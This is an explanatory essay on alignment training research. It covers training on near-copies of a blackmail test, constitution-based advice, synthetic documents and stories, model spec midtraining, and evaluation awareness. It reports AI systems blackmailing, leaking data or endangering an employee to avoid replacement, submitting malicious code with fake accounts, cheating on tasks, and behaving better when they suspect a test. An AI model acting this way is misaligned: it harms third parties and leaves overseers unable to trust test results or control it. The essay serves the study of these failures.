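The advice data worked as well as the largest set of near-copies with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It was chat without tools, just like most of the safety data that had failed, so the missing tools can't be the whole explanation for that failure. Subject matter may have been just as important. The simple chat environments that Kutasov and colleagues describe mostly contain a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. Such prompts can teach a model to refuse a user, but they offer little practice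 in weighing a goal against the rules for pursuing it, which is the subject of the advice chats.

### Why a low score can hide the wider fault

Developers use the blackmail test, in which an office assistant learns of Kyle's affair, because a model that fails it may also behave badly in situations they have not thought of. They do not expect a real assistant to encounter this scenario. The test is informative only while its results correlate with behaviour in other situations, and training on near-copies of the test can break that correlation.

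Suppose a model puts its goal ahead of people's interests, and as a result it resorts to blackmail in 20% of tests and deletes inconvenient records in 20% of certain situations the developer hasn't tested. Training on blackmail scenarios might reduce the blackmail rate to 1% but the deletion rate only to 18%. The model would then pass the test while still deleting records almost as often. The developer would have lost the fair warning of deletions that the test gave before training.

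Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. These models differ in other ways, including further changes to the training data and rewards, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the near-copies caused.

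The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better controlled. Kutasov and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies. On the honeypot tests alone, the advice and the largest set of near-copies did about equally well.

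Training on near-copies of the test is still reasonable when the problem is narrow. For example, if one specific trick gets around a model's safeguards, the researchers say a developer can fix this by training on that trick. But they considered blackmail a symptom of a much broader problem.

### Rewriting the answers

The advice dataset was small, but its examples took several steps to produce:

1. Claude divided Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, into principles and invented a dilemma to test each one.
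2. It drafted the user's message, then revised it to sound more like a real person.
3. It wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the relevant part of the constitution.
4. A new instance of Claude reread the conversation alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The researchers left out steps to see which mattered. When they skipped revising the user's message, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error of the full result. When they skipped the final rewrite of the answer, it was 19%, hardly better than the 22% before any training. Most of the benefit of the advice data therefore depended on rewriting the answers, not just on the topic. This is easy to miss when people cite the 3 million tokens as evidence that little data is needed.

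This result may depend on the model that wrote the answers, Claude Sonnet 4, whose first drafts had the same weaknesses the researchers were trying to correct. The researchers expect that newer models could combine some of the steps.

### Documents and stories

If the model falls back on its pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a developer can also try to change what it falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a model on these by next-token prediction, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general conversations. With a large, well-constructed set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

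The 19% rate is not comparable to the 1% from advice. The 1% is an average over three tests for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that had already been through Anthropic's full training. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in a model that had much less training. The blackmail rate was also still falling as the researchers added documents, up to 350 million tokens.

The model learned the facts less well when the same material was turned into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The researchers suggest this is because the model absorbs facts mainly from documents during pretraining, whereas chat training teaches it how to use what it already knows. They suggest that training it to give answers in chat that its knowledge doesn't support may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

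Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. The stories also narrated the AI's thoughts, so the model could learn the reasons behind the AI's actions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

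Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they were not just memorising it. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully taken on the character that the documents describe. Claude Opus 4.5 still answered the two questions differently.

### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

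In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied the same idea in models from outside the company. A *model spec*, such as Claude's constitution, sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about the spec.

They first used an experiment about cheese to show why this might help. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American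 values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were identical, so the documents must have determined how each copy generalized from them.

The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on simple conversations in line with the spec and tested them in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. The agent could prevent its replacement by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

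| Model | Original rate of misbehaviour | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on documents alone fell far short of the results in the last column. Adding the documents to fine-tuning let Qwen2.5 reach a similar result with about 40 times fewer conversations than fine-tuning alone. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents.

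When fine-tuned on enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions then almost never misbehaved, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference. The spec was also about self-preservation, the motive the test is designed to provoke. The documents therefore had more in common with the test than Anthropic's general stories did, even though the fine-tuning conversations involved no agent tasks.

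Li, Wichers and colleagues also used the method to compare kinds of spec. They started with five rules and either explained the values behind them or split them into many detailed rules. The two expanded versions were equal in length. Both reduced misbehaviour compared with the five rules alone, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more rules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with more rules.

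### What reinforcement learning showed

The results for near-copies, advice and model specs all come from supervised training, and models also learned from the documents and stories by predicting text, without a reward. These results show that a model can learn behaviour that carries over to agent tasks, but they don't show that RLHF would teach it. Kutasov and colleagues chose supervised training because it let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. They say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they give no figures.

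Two of their experiments used reinforcement learning, and one of these tested whether it would reduce the earlier gains. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those were then trained on high-quality conversations about harmlessness or Claude's values. All four then received reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the researchers describe the final models as qualitatively better. They did not test whether the advantage would survive long training on coding or other tasks where a model might learn to cheat.

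The other experiment is the most directly relevant to the prompts used in RLHF. Starting from an early fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers trained on harmful requests and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In some environments, they left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and a longer, more varied system prompt. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation. Even so, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests than when all the environments were plain chat.

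Listing tools in safety prompts could help even if the model never uses them, because it removes a misleading clue. If safety prompts never mention tools and coding tasks usually do, a model can learn to be careful only when no tools are listed. In terms of Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture model, a component that is careful only in plain chat earns less reward once some harmful requests come with tool definitions. But a component that gives safe answers and takes unsafe actions would still earn full reward, because no prompt requires an action, so catching it would take real agent tasks.

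*Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in its introduction but describes it more safely in its results section, as "small but significant". The experiment changed the tool definitions and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the reduction. Still, the result agrees with MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training helped their cheating models.

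All of these reinforcement learning results come from one company's models and training environments, and the experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has used the new methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but it made other improvements at the same time. The researchers say they don't fully understand why the methods work and don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

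### When the model suspects a test

A low rate on a honeypot test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the models could not have read about it. A model can still suspect a test because the situation looks contrived, and one trained on thousands of honeypots may be especially good at spotting another.

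The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which in 96% of runs of one pre-release test considered whether it was in an evaluation.

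Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $s$ of runs. It misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ when it suspects one and $m_0$ when it doesn't. The test then measures

$$s\,m_1 + (1 - s)\,m_0$$

If $s$ is 96%, $m_1$ is zero and $m_0$ is 20%, the measured rate is 0.8%. A developer could take this for a nearly perfect result, although the model would misbehave one time in five when it believed the situation was real. If suspicion made no difference to behaviour, the same 0.8% would be accurate. The developer can't tell which case applies from the 96% figure alone. A model can also consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is.

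A model may not write down its suspicion, so reading its written reasoning is not a complete check either. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. In OpenAI's own tests, agents also wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

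Anthropic has looked for such suspicions inside the network. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. An AI judge using evidence from the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether the change was for better or worse.

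Two attempts to measure the effect gave results that seem to conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, after cheating very rarely on most of peralice's honeypots, so a low honeypot score was a poor guide to its behaviour on that task.

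In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they examined did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results considerably if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning because it thinks doing so will improve its score.

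This may explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect. The line described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which revealed part of the objective as well as that the model was being tested. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so this is only one possibility.

The same uncertainty applies to a real incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an uninvolved developer's project, then used fake accounts to press for approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models showed far less of this behaviour in follow-up tests. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but the institute says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

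Misbehaviour in a test is useful evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model writes about simulations. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that some failures may still exaggerate the problem, because the agent misunderstood the test's purpose.

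A developer can reduce the uncertainty by comparing a model's test results with its decisions in similar situations in real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two directly. The comparison is harder for blackmail, because a developer can't wait for enough real cases to calculate a rate.
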